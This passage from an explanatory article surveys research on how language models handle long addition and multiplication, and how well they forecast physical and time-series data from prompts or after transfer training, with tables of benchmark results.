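Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mainly made mistakes by misaligning the numbers. Some models also gave answers that were far too long, occasionally running to thousands of digits.

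The tokenizer affects misalignment. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The last group is complete only if the number's length is a multiple of three, and GPT-5 was clearly more accurate at those lengths. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also use three-digit groups, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, whose tokens hold one digit each, most often shifted it by one. But the models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall, so longer tokens may help except when a short one is left over at the end.

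Close carry errors look more like independent accidents. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the same formula in 2023 to language models that write one token after another. Two random digits add up to 9 or 10 about 19% of the time, so roughly a fifth of the columns in a sum are close carries. If a model gets 98% of these columns right (p = 0.02), it will correctly answer 92% of 20-digit sums with 4 close carries, 74% of 75-digit sums with 15, and only 2% of 1,000-digit sums with 190.

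To test the formula, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first slip. If slips are independent, these counts should follow a geometric distribution, with the first slip most likely at the first close carry and a little less likely at each one after it. The counts fit this distribution well for Gemma 3 27B and fairly well for the others. Several models slipped less often at the last close carry than the formula predicts, because they were more accurate near the right-hand end.

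### Why the middle of a product is hard

In multiplication, distant digits interact even without carries. Number the digits of two four-digit numbers from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. The column for the k-th digit of the product collects every pair aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, together with the carry from the column before:

total = sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k, plus the carry

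The last digit of the total is the k-th digit of the product, and the remaining digits are carried to the next column. The calculation for 3,478 × 5,926 is as follows.

| Column | Digit pairs | Sum of pairs | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8×6 | 48 | 0 | 48 | 8 |
| 1 | 8×2, 7×6 | 58 | 4 | 62 | 2 |
| 2 | 8×9, 7×2, 4×6 | 110 | 6 | 116 | 6 |
| 3 | 8×5, 7×9, 4×2, 3×6 | 129 | 11 | 140 | 0 |
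| 4 | 7×5, 4×9, 3×2 | 77 | 14 | 91 | 1 |
| 5 | 4×5, 3×9 | 47 | 9 | 56 | 6 |
| 6 | 3×5 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The product is 20,610,628. The digit in column 3 depends on all eight digits of the two numbers, because four pairs of digits are multiplied in that column and six more pairs contribute to the carry into it. If the model got a carry of 10 instead of 11, its total for the column would be 139, so it would write 9 instead of 0 and pass on the wrong carry. The units digit depends on only one pair, and the leading digits follow largely from the rough size of the answer.

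Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on products of this size. The networks started from random weights, so they had learned nothing from text, and they wrote the units digit first, which is convenient for carrying. A two-layer network trained on 80,800 question-and-answer examples got fewer than 1% of new products right, though it got about 81% of the individual digits right. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly and the third-lowest later, but never learned the other four. A 12-layer network did no better.

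They then trained the two-layer network using implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first included the written working, and they removed a little more of it at each stage until only the question and the answer remained. This network got every test product right without writing out any working. The architecture was the same, so a two-layer transformer can do the task, but ordinary training fails to find the solution.

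In the successful network, the first layer's attention picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the sequence. The second layer collects the stored products that the next digit needs. Unlike the failed network, the successful one also represents the ten digits with Fourier features. Bai and colleagues concluded that ordinary training gets stuck before it builds the links between distant digits. To support this, they added a second training target, the running total of each column, and the two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without being given written working.

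Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the long-range links come from writing the numbers in a line and not from multiplication itself. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits. Wei lays out two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. At every step the cells' contents move diagonally towards the first column, where carries pass from one cell to the next, so each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours.

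A network with 321 weights learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. Applied repeatedly, it multiplied correctly in every test, with numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). Small transformers trained on the same grid also learned the single step perfectly, but when Wei applied them repeatedly to grids larger than the training grids, their accuracy fell to zero. Wei attributes the failure to attention weights, which change with the size of the grid.

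The experiment shows that multiplication is easy with a suitable layout and enough steps, but it doesn't refute Bai and colleagues on the case they studied. Wei's grid already contains all the digit products, placed where the rule needs them, and the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers. A language model that answers at once has the digits in a row and a fixed number of layers, so it has to combine distant digits, and Wei grants that the dependency is real under those conditions. Both successful recipes train the network on correct intermediate results. In practice, then, a model probably needs somewhere to keep its working, and written steps provide that.

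### Wrong products of about the right size

Exact accuracy counts an answer that is off by one the same as a wild guess. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) measured how far off the wrong answers were. In October 2026 they gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits. The prompt was only the problem and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, so they had no room to write out intermediate steps.

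| Model | Products exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% |

Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, its answer was off by an average of 1.1% of the true product. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, that would be about 19. If correct answers count as zero error, the average over all the problems is about 0.5%.

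This agrees with the finding that models estimate size separately from digits. The error also depends partly on which digits are wrong. The product 345 × 678 is 233,910, and getting the tens digit wrong by 2 changes it by less than 0.01%. A wrong first digit can change an answer by tens of per cent, so a mean error of 1.1% suggests that the model seldom got the first digit wrong.

The wrong digits also followed a pattern. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong and correct digits were both even or both odd. Random wrong digits would match in this way about 44% of the time. A model might produce this pattern if it kept its wave with a period of 2 but lost the finer information about the digit, but Bolton and colleagues haven't yet looked inside the model to check. The effect was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma.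 The noisy-carry account of addition did not extend to multiplication. Its best-fitting curve for Qwen3.5-2B predicted the errors worse than a flat line.

### Answers at once, in writing and with code

Larger models have become much better at answering immediately, without reasoning first. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with reasoning switched off, giving them ten solved examples and then 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers. In the July 2026 results, GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. A few years earlier, GPT-4 failed at products of this length, according to work that Bai and colleagues cite.

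These percentages do not reliably rank the models, because Baherwani and colleagues could not control how each company ran its model. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through a commercial service but 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves. The models also predate the GPT-6 series.

Performance can fall steeply with each additional digit. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, summarised the difficulty of a product as its load, the total number of digits multiplied by the number of digits that aren't zero. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. Their fitted curve for GPT-5.4 with typed numbers is

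probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(11.08 − 0.161 × load))

This gives about 96% for three digits times four with no zeros, 68% for four times four and 12% for four times five. Balter and colleagues relate such declines to the independent-error formula, where n is now the number of single-digit operations. When they presented the same problems as images and sound, the models identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time but still got the products wrong, so the errors came from the calculation.

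Unlike the other models in their study, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to drop only at about 360, which corresponds to two ten-digit numbers. It also produced at least ten times as much output as the others, which suggests it was working out the products in writing.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on written working in late 2026. On October 31, Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems, 20 at each length, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Mohsenvand describes running the commercial models at high reasoning effort and mentions no calculator or code tool for them. The table shows results for six models that reasoned in writing.

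| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 digits (20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (20) | Products of 2 to 20 digits (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The three commercial models made no mistakes when adding numbers of up to 100 digits, the range in which the 2025 models often failed, or when multiplying 20-digit numbers, which involves 400 pairs of digits. On the longest sums, which had 1,000 digits, GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 right. A sum of that length has about 190 close carries. If the model's only mistakes were independent slips at those carries, it would slip at about one in 3,700 of them, though an estimate from 20 problems is very rough.

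Most of the remaining mistakes by Gemini 4 Argon, and by most of the open models, came from running out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the limit, but their wrong answers looked like their correct ones and differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits. A user could spot these errors only by checking the sum.

Writing out its reasoning helps a model only if it can finish. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220 problems when it answered directly but only 3 when it reasoned first, because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning on the other 217.

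Systems of this generation also do research mathematics. Bolton and colleagues note that language models have settled open problems, including some conjectures of Paul Erdős, and have produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. A model can prove a new theorem and still make a carrying error when adding 300-digit numbers. Proofs seldom require such sums, and accuracy on them is a poor measure of general mathematical ability.

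The length of the numbers matters much less when a model can run code. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without this ability. When it could run code, the model usually wrote a short Python script, and Gemini with code was the only system in the study whose accuracy did not drop significantly on longer numbers. It still made a few errors, when it didn't run code or when it copied the result incorrectly.

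Mohsenvand's system lies between written working and a tool. Conventional software lays out the problem on a grid and shows Qwen3.5-0.8B three cells at a time. The model, with a small set of added trained weights, supplies the digit, the carry and the next operation. Only 2,446 views can occur, and Mohsenvand checked the model on all of them. Mohsenvand also proved that passing these checks makes the model exact for numbers of any length, provided that the surrounding software is correct. The system solved all 220 problems. Testing alone cannot give such a guarantee for a chain of thought, because each step can depend on everything written before it, and no finite set of tests covers all the possibilities.

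A question still has to be turned into a calculation before the grid can solve it. In a conversational version of the system, the model itself decides when to use the grid and what to enter. It wrote the correct calculation for 92.8% of new word problems. For the rest, it entered the wrong calculation, which the grid then carried out exactly.

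## Forecasting physical systems from examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In prompt-only forecasting, the examples are the past values of the series, and the model has to infer from them how the system behaves. Simulated systems make good tests because the researchers know the exact rule that produced the numbers.

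### Chaotic and random series

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, gave LLaMA-2 series of about a thousand values, with no instructions and no description of the system. One of their systems was the logistic map, originally a model of population growth, in which each value determines the next:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) = r × xₜ × (1 − xₜ)

At r = 3.9, the setting used in the experiment, the logistic map is chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. Two series that start at 0.300 and 0.301 reach 0.579 and 0.477 after eight steps.

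Liu and colleagues also added a small random disturbance to each value before applying the rule. The next value then follows roughly a bell curve. If the disturbance has standard deviation σ, the curve has

mean f(xₜ) and standard deviation σ × |r × (1 − 2xₜ)|

With σ = 0.01, a current value of 0.3 leads to a next value of 0.819 ± 0.016, while 0.9 leads to 0.351 ± 0.031. A good forecaster therefore has to learn both the likely next value and its uncertainty.

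The model's probabilities for successive digits give its forecast distribution, but a single run gives second-digit probabilities only for the first digit that occurs in the series. To fill in the rest, Liu and colleagues swapped in other digits and ran the model again. A complete distribution for one three-digit value would take 100 runs, so they refined only the likely ranges. They then measured how far the forecast probabilities q were from the true probabilities p with the Bhattacharyya distance:

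distance = −ln Σ √(pᵢ × qᵢ)

It is zero when the two distributions match. If two outcomes are equally likely, a forecast of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.005, and a forecast of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.11.

This distance fell roughly as a power of the number of values in the series. After 979 values of the noisy logistic map, the 13-billion-weight model's distribution was close to the true one, and its spread varied correctly with the current value. The model also learned systems that jump at random among four states. Liu and colleagues drew the transition probabilities at random, so the model can't have memorised them. But even the 70-billion-weight version could handle at most nine states.

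Brownian motion, the random movement of a particle in a fluid, did not follow the power law. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stationary distribution, meaning that the particle's position never settles into a stable pattern.

On the other systems, the model improved at about the same rate as some standard methods, including one that counts which state follows which and another that trains a small neural network on the series. The model learned the rules from the prompt about as well as a purpose-built method would, but the comparison doesn't show how.

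### Continuing the solutions of differential equations

Bao and colleagues moved on to systems that vary in space as well as time. They gave Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights the values along a line of grid points at successive moments, in the three-digit format described earlier. Their main test was the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how the components of a metal alloy separate:

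∂u/∂t = 0.001 × ∂²u/∂x² − 2(u³ − u)

The left side is the rate of change of u at a point. The first term on the right smooths out differences between neighbouring points, and the second pushes u towards −1 or 1. Each test started from a random curve.

A simple classical solver replaces the derivatives with differences between grid values. With time step Δt and grid spacing Δx, it updates every point i by

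new uᵢ = uᵢ + Δt × [0.001 × (uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁) / Δx² − 2(uᵢ³ − uᵢ)]

The solver needs the equation and only the latest state. The language model receives the earlier states as well, but no equation.

In the one-step test, the models predicted the final state of a line of 14 points. As the number of time steps N_T rose from 2 to 40, the RMSE fell roughly as 1/N_T. From about ten steps onward, the decline matched that of the classical solvers, and the largest model was as accurate as the solvers, sometimes more accurate.

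The 1/N_T slope is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The simulated period was always 0.5 time units, so doubling the number of time steps, N_T, halves the time the system has to change between the last known state and the target. Repeating the last known state would therefore also give an error that falls roughly as 1/N_T. The size of the error is more informative, because with enough time steps in the prompt, the two larger models had errors about ten times smaller than repetition did.

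Finer spatial grids made the forecasts worse. With 50 time steps, the RMSE rose roughly in proportion to the number of grid points, which ranged from 2 to 40. The smallest model deteriorated fastest and became less accurate than repetition. A classical solver normally becomes more accurate on a finer grid, because closer points give better estimates of the derivatives and a stable scheme keeps errors under control. A language model has to write more tokens for a finer grid, 79 for 40 points, and it can make an error at each one. This is a serious obstacle to practical use, because most physical fields need far more than 40 points.

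Bao and colleagues also ran rollouts in which the models received 16 states and predicted the next ten. The error grew as a power of the number of steps, much as it does in a stable classical solver, and none of the forecasts diverged. But the models became more confident during the rollout as their errors grew, so their probabilities are a poor guide to the reliability of a long forecast.

The same trends appeared for the heat equation, the wave equation and the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a population that grows and spreads. Faster waves were harder to predict. Phi-4 and SmolLM3, which come from other companies, behaved similarly. The smaller Llama models did worse after tuning for conversation, which matters to people who give measurements to a chatbot.

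### Three stages in the output probabilities

To find out how the forecasts change as the prompt gets longer, Bao and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's probabilities at each grid point:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one token and about 2.1 when it considers eight tokens equally likely.

With N_T = 2, the models assigned almost all their probability to commas in the right places, but their numbers bore little relation to the solution. Between 2 and 10 steps, entropy peaked as the models spread their probability over many possible values, and the error fell fastest. From about 10 steps, entropy fell again and the probability concentrated near the right values. Bao and colleagues call these stages syntax-only, exploratory and consolidation. The labels describe the output, and several different internal procedures could produce the same sequence of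 stages.

They state that they "do not propose to employ LLMs as a new kind of PDE solver", and their results support that decision. Anyone who knows the equation can run a conventional solver, which needs far less computation and becomes more accurate on a finer grid.

### Forecasting by copying

Some of these results may have a simple explanation. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, built on the observation that Chronos, the forecaster that treats binned values as words, often predicts a chaotic system by finding an earlier stretch that resembles the latest one and copying what came next. They turned this into a method of its own:

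1. Take the last D values of the series.
2. Compare them with every stretch of D values that ends before they begin, and find the one at the smallest Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences).
3. Copy everything that followed that stretch, up to the end of the series.
4. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied part.

Suppose a harbour gauge records these water levels in metres: 2.1, 4.8, 6.9, 4.2, 1.3, 2.9, 5.9, 6.4, 3.1, 1.2, 3.0, 5.7. With D = 3, the method looks for the best match to the last three levels (1.2, 3.0, 5.7).

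| Earlier stretch | Distance |
|---|---|
| 2.1, 4.8, 6.9 | 2.34 |
| 4.8, 6.9, 4.2 | 5.52 |
| 6.9, 4.2, 1.3 | 7.30 |
| 4.2, 1.3, 2.9 | 4.44 |
| 1.3, 2.9, 5.9 | 0.24 |
| 2.9, 5.9, 6.4 | 3.43 |
| 5.9, 6.4, 3.1 | 6.36 |

The best match is 1.3, 2.9, 5.9, so the forecast is 6.4, 3.1, 1.2, 3.0, 5.7, and then the same five values again. The method involves no training or knowledge of tides. It can't predict a level that the gauge hasn't recorded, so it would miss a record storm surge.

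Zhang and Gilpin compared parroting with six pretrained forecasters on 135 simulated chaotic systems, usually with 512 past values. They measured time in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. The table shows how long five methods' forecasts stayed accurate with random noise equal to 0.1% or 10% of each series' standard deviation.

| Method | Lyapunov times, 0.1% noise | Lyapunov times, 10% noise |
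|---|---|---|
| Context parroting | 2.17 | 1.04 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Parroting also needed about a millionth of the computation Chronos needed. Over 50 steps, parroting's average error was 0.62 on recordings of heartbeats, against 0.68 for the best of the other methods, and 0.08 against 0.11 on electronic circuits. Two of the pretrained models were slightly more accurate than parroting on a simulated turbulent flow. The differences on heartbeats and turbulent flow are small compared with the variation between individual forecasts.

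Part of the reason is that several of the pretrained models soon flatten their forecasts towards the average. Training on squared error encourages this, because the average minimises the expected error when the timing of the next swing is uncertain. Chronos beat parroting when the series was short, so it must do more than copy. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents a more flexible forecaster that becomes identical to parroting when two of its parameters are zero.

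### Why longer prompts help a copier

Parroting produces a power law like the one Liu and colleagues found. A longer series is more likely to contain a close match, and for a system whose states fill a region of dimension d, the distance to the best match shrinks with the series length L as

error ∝ L^(−1/d)

Halving the error takes four times as much data when d = 2 and about a million times as much (2²⁰) when d = 20. The measured rates of improvement across the chaotic systems agreed well with this prediction.

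Copying could also explain why Brownian motion was an exception, since a particle that keeps moving to new positions gives the model no good earlier matches to copy. It could explain the forecasts of uncertainty too. If a model pools the values that followed each earlier value near 0.9, their spread approximates the spread of possible next values. But Zhang and Gilpin tested no text-trained models, so copying is a plausible explanation for LLaMA-2 that their study did not check.

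Longer prompts help less when neighbouring values are similar. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out the effect for a simplified transformer that learns linear relationships from its prompt. When the new case is unrelated to the examples, ℓ correlated examples are worth only

ℓ × (1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the variance of the noise, and k₂ is 1 for independent examples and larger for correlated ones. With ρ = 0.1 and k₂ = 5, a hundred examples do the work of 22. If the new case is itself correlated with the recent examples, as in most physical series, the model can exploit that and its error falls. Still, a thermometer read every minute rather than every hour supplies 60 times as many numbers but much less than 60 times as much information.

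### Copying circuits in transformers

Text is full of repeated names and phrases, so learning to copy lowers a language model's training penalty. Researchers have found that transformers do this with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence ABCAB as an example. A head in an early layer stores at each position which token came just before it, so C's position records that B preceded it. At the final B, the induction head finds the position preceded by B, which holds C, and raises the probability of C as the next token. The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

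Attention closely resembles parroting. The latest stretch is the query, the earlier stretches are the keys, and the head retrieves the values that followed them. Unlike parroting, which gives all the weight to the closest match, attention spreads it over several. This matters because measurements seldom repeat exactly. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit of this kind can also use partial matches and weight them by similarity.

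*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much language models depend on induction heads to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. With these heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. The models therefore relied heavily on induction heads to learn these sequences, though the sequences did not come from physical systems.

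### Can copying explain the equation results?

The simplest form of copying, which finds the earlier state closest to the latest one and repeats what followed it, can't explain the models' accuracy. Solutions of the Allen–Cahn and heat equations settle down over time and don't return to earlier states, so the closest match is usually the state just before the latest one. Copying what followed it therefore means repeating the latest state, and the larger Llama models clearly outperformed that method. In a longer test, with 31 known states and 15 predicted ones, the models also beat a linear model that Bao and colleagues had fitted to the same prompt.

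The model could still be copying in a subtler way. The equation applies the same rule at every point, and the change at a point depends only on its own value and those close to it. A model could therefore look in the prompt for three neighbouring values similar to those around the point it is predicting, and copy what happened there one step later. A prompt with 31 states of 14 points contains about 400 such examples, and averaging several good matches would approximate the equation. Bao and colleagues ruled out plain repetition, but they did not include nearest-neighbour copying among their comparisons.

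Bao and colleagues also cite conservation of energy as a sign that the largest model had learned more than surface patterns. The total heat in a perfectly insulated rod stays constant, and the model kept it closer to constant than classical solvers did on the same coarse grid. But repeating the last state would keep the total exactly constant, so this result is compatible with copying.

Evidence from inside a model would be more direct. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-14B predict the motion of three masses connected by springs. Its forecasts improved as the history in the prompt grew from 32 to 512 steps. Some components of the model's internal vectors correlated with the system's energy, which was not given in the prompt, and the correlation strengthened with longer histories. The components most correlated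 with energy also had more influence on the predicted numbers, but the components correlated with position did not. They conclude that the energy signal is not just copied from the input.

This is suggestive, but the task was easy. The prompt described the system in words, and the researchers supplied the true positions of two masses at every step, so the model had to predict only the third. And because the energy of a set of springs depends on how widely the masses swing, a model that only tracked the size of past swings might show the same correlation.

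### Sensitivity to noise

Bao and colleagues used simulated equation data without noise, and they leave noisy measurements to future work. That is a significant gap, because Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* that noise can ruin prompted forecasts. GPT-4 continued smooth mathematical curves almost perfectly, but its errors increased sharply when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to curves on a scale from 0 to 1.

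They also added noise to a collection of real series and compared language models with DLinear-S, a linear model they trained only on the series in the prompt. The table gives the mean absolute error.

| Model | Original data | Gaussian noise | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.912 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.846 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | 1.000 |
| DLinear-S | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.711 |

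GPT-4 and the larger LLaMA were slightly more accurate than the linear model on the original data, but not on noisy data. Smoothing the input first slightly improved accuracy on some datasets and reduced it on others. Longer prompts helped the language models only a little and the linear model much more.

Copying itself is not this sensitive to noise. In Zhang and Gilpin's tests, raising the noise from 0.1% to 1% shortened parroting's accurate forecasts only from 2.17 to 2.10 Lyapunov times. Park and colleagues suspect that the language models' sensitivity comes from how they encode numbers. A disturbance of 0.001 can turn 0.499 into 0.500, which changes every digit after the decimal point, so a circuit that matches tokens may fail to match the pattern. They did not test this explanation, and their models date from 2024 or earlier.

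### Prompted models against specialised forecasters

For most forecasting jobs, the obvious alternative to a prompted language model is a time-series foundation model such as Chronos or TimesFM, pretrained on large collections of series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that on the benchmark GIFT-Eval, three of these models had lower errors than every statistical and neural baseline in its comparison, without any training on the target series. However, *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites benchmarks in which carefully tuned single-task models match or beat foundation models, and statistical methods do better on irregular series.

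Park and colleagues found that recent forecasters trained on the relevant data were more accurate than prompted LLaMA 3.1 70B and GPT models. Linear models trained on a single input series were also more accurate, and training and running them took less time than a prompted LLaMA-2 7B needed to write its forecast.

*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) compared direct prompting of language models with two specialised models, Chronos and TimesFM, on tasks that come with written information, such as a notice of a heatwave. Only the language models could read this information, which should have favoured them. On a benchmark where the text contains clear clues to the future, Qwen2.5-7B beat both specialised models when it reasoned in writing first, with errors 13–20% lower. The three other language models, using the same method, had errors 27–134% higher than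 TimesFM, the stronger of the two specialised models. All four language models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, so we can't infer from these results how the largest models of late 2026 would do.

On a second benchmark, some of the language models' errors were several orders of magnitude larger than those of the specialised models. Nguyen and colleagues traced the worst cases mainly to mistakes about scale or units. The models often had the trend right but, for instance, confused a percentage between 0 and 8 with a count. Mixing in irrelevant sentences from other tasks also raised the error, by about 20% with direct prompting and 29% with written reasoning.

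They got steadier results by having Chronos or TimesFM generate several candidate forecasts and a language model choose among them based on the text. In all 16 combinations of models and benchmarks, this was at least as accurate as the specialised model alone, and it reduced the error by up to about 6% on the first benchmark and 60% on the second. Misleading text could still lead the language model to pick a worse candidate, but it did less damage because the language model could not produce an absurd number of its own.

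## What text-trained weights add after training on physical data

Unlike prompting, weight transfer involves training connectors, and sometimes the text-trained backbone too, on the measurements. Such systems often forecast well, but researchers have disagreed since 2021 about how much of that success comes from the text. Much of the disagreement arises because different groups chose different comparisons.

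### A frozen GPT-2 and an untuned learning rate

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, a text-trained model with 124 million weights. They trained only new input and output layers, the vectors that mark each position, and the factors that rescale vectors between layers, which together made up less than 0.1% of the network on a typical task. The new layers processed each token separately, so any calculation that combined tokens had to use attention weights learned from text.

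The seven tasks all involved classification or recall, not forecasting. They included evaluating nested list operations, recognising images and assigning proteins to folds. The frozen GPT-2 was about as accurate as transformers trained from scratch. Lu and colleagues also froze networks with other starting weights, and the table shows the accuracy of each on four of the tasks.

| What the frozen network had learned | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs | Grey photographs, one pixel at a time | Protein folds |
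|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 98.0% | 68.2% | 38.6% | 12.7% |
| Nothing (random weights) | 91.7% | 61.7% | 36.1% | 9.3% |
| Recalling strings of bits | 97.8% | 62.6% | 36.7% | 7.8% |
| Classifying images | 97.8% | 72.5% | 43.0% | 7.5% |

Text-trained weights beat random ones on every task that the random network did not already solve perfectly. On handwritten digits, the random weights added nothing over a linear classifier applied directly to the pixels, which is about 92% accurate.

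Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, suspected that the earlier results of Lu and colleagues depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for almost every task, which put the fully trained networks at a disadvantage because it is just below the rate at which a fully trained GPT-2 collapses. Rothermel and colleagues reran four tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best rate on separate validation data, and repeated each run three times. They also fixed the list task, where the original code had cut off every sequence at 512 tokens and dropped the closing brackets, making the long problems impossible to solve.

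| Version of GPT-2 | List operations | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs | Grey photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, text-trained | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| All weights trained, random start | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| All weights trained, text-trained start | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

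With a suitable learning rate, training the whole network from random weights beat the frozen text-trained network on all four tasks and took fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. Training the whole network from text-trained weights gave the best result on the pixel task and did slightly better than random weights on the digits. On the other two tasks, the starting weights made no clear difference.

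The pixel task is the closest of the four to a physical field. The network receives 1,024 brightness values in a row and must learn which were neighbours in the picture. Rothermel and colleagues kept the version from each run that did best on the validation data, so the gain on this task is unlikely to reflect only faster training, though they capped the number of training steps.

### Removing the language model

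In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three published forecasters. OneFitsAll and CALF use GPT-2, and Time-LLM uses a frozen LLaMA. For each, they built one version without the language model, one with a single attention layer in its place, and one with a single transformer block in its place. They trained the replacement layers from random weights and kept the rest of the system the same.

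They compared the versions on 13 datasets, including weather, road traffic, electricity use and readings from electrical transformers, using two measures of error for each. One of the simpler versions had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, in 22 for CALF and in 19 for OneFitsAll. This count favours the simpler versions because there were three of them and only one original. If all four were equally good, a simpler one would have the lowest error in 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons by chance. The result for OneFitsAll therefore suggests that the language model made no difference, while Time-LLM would have been more accurate without it.

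Time-LLM has 6.6 billion weights and took 50 hours to train on the weather data, while its simpler versions took about two minutes.

Language models compared better with their replacements on the weather data than on most other datasets. CALF had a lower error with GPT-2 than with any replacement, and OneFitsAll did at least as well with GPT-2 as with any replacement, but the margins over the best replacement were below 2%. Time-LLM had a 6–8% higher error with its language model than with the best replacement.

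Tan and colleagues also ran a random-weight control on CALF, using eight of the datasets. When they froze the language model, text-trained weights did better than random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, by about 3% at most. When they trained it, random initial weights did better in 9 and text-trained weights in 7. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the text-trained model could change only through small added matrices while the random one could train all its weights. Still, the pattern resembles the results for images, in that text training gives a frozen network an advantage over a random one, but most of that advantage disappears once the random network is trained.

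The researchers also shuffled the input values, which should have hurt Time-LLM more than its simpler versions if the language model made better use of their order. On hourly electrical transformer readings, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and the simpler versions' errors by 50–56%. The researchers then cut the training data to a tenth, where prior knowledge should help most. Time-LLM performed about as well as the version without a language model, and at least one of CALF's simpler versions beat the original in 12 of 14 comparisons.

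### A larger test with unseen datasets

Qiu and colleagues replied that these experiments were too narrow to show what pretraining offers. Each model had trained on one fairly small dataset and then forecast more of the same data, and some used only part of the language model. Qiu and colleagues collected 62 datasets with 8 billion observations. They trained on 55 of them together, then tested on held-out parts of ten of those and on the seven left out of training. The forecasts ran from 96 to 720 steps ahead.

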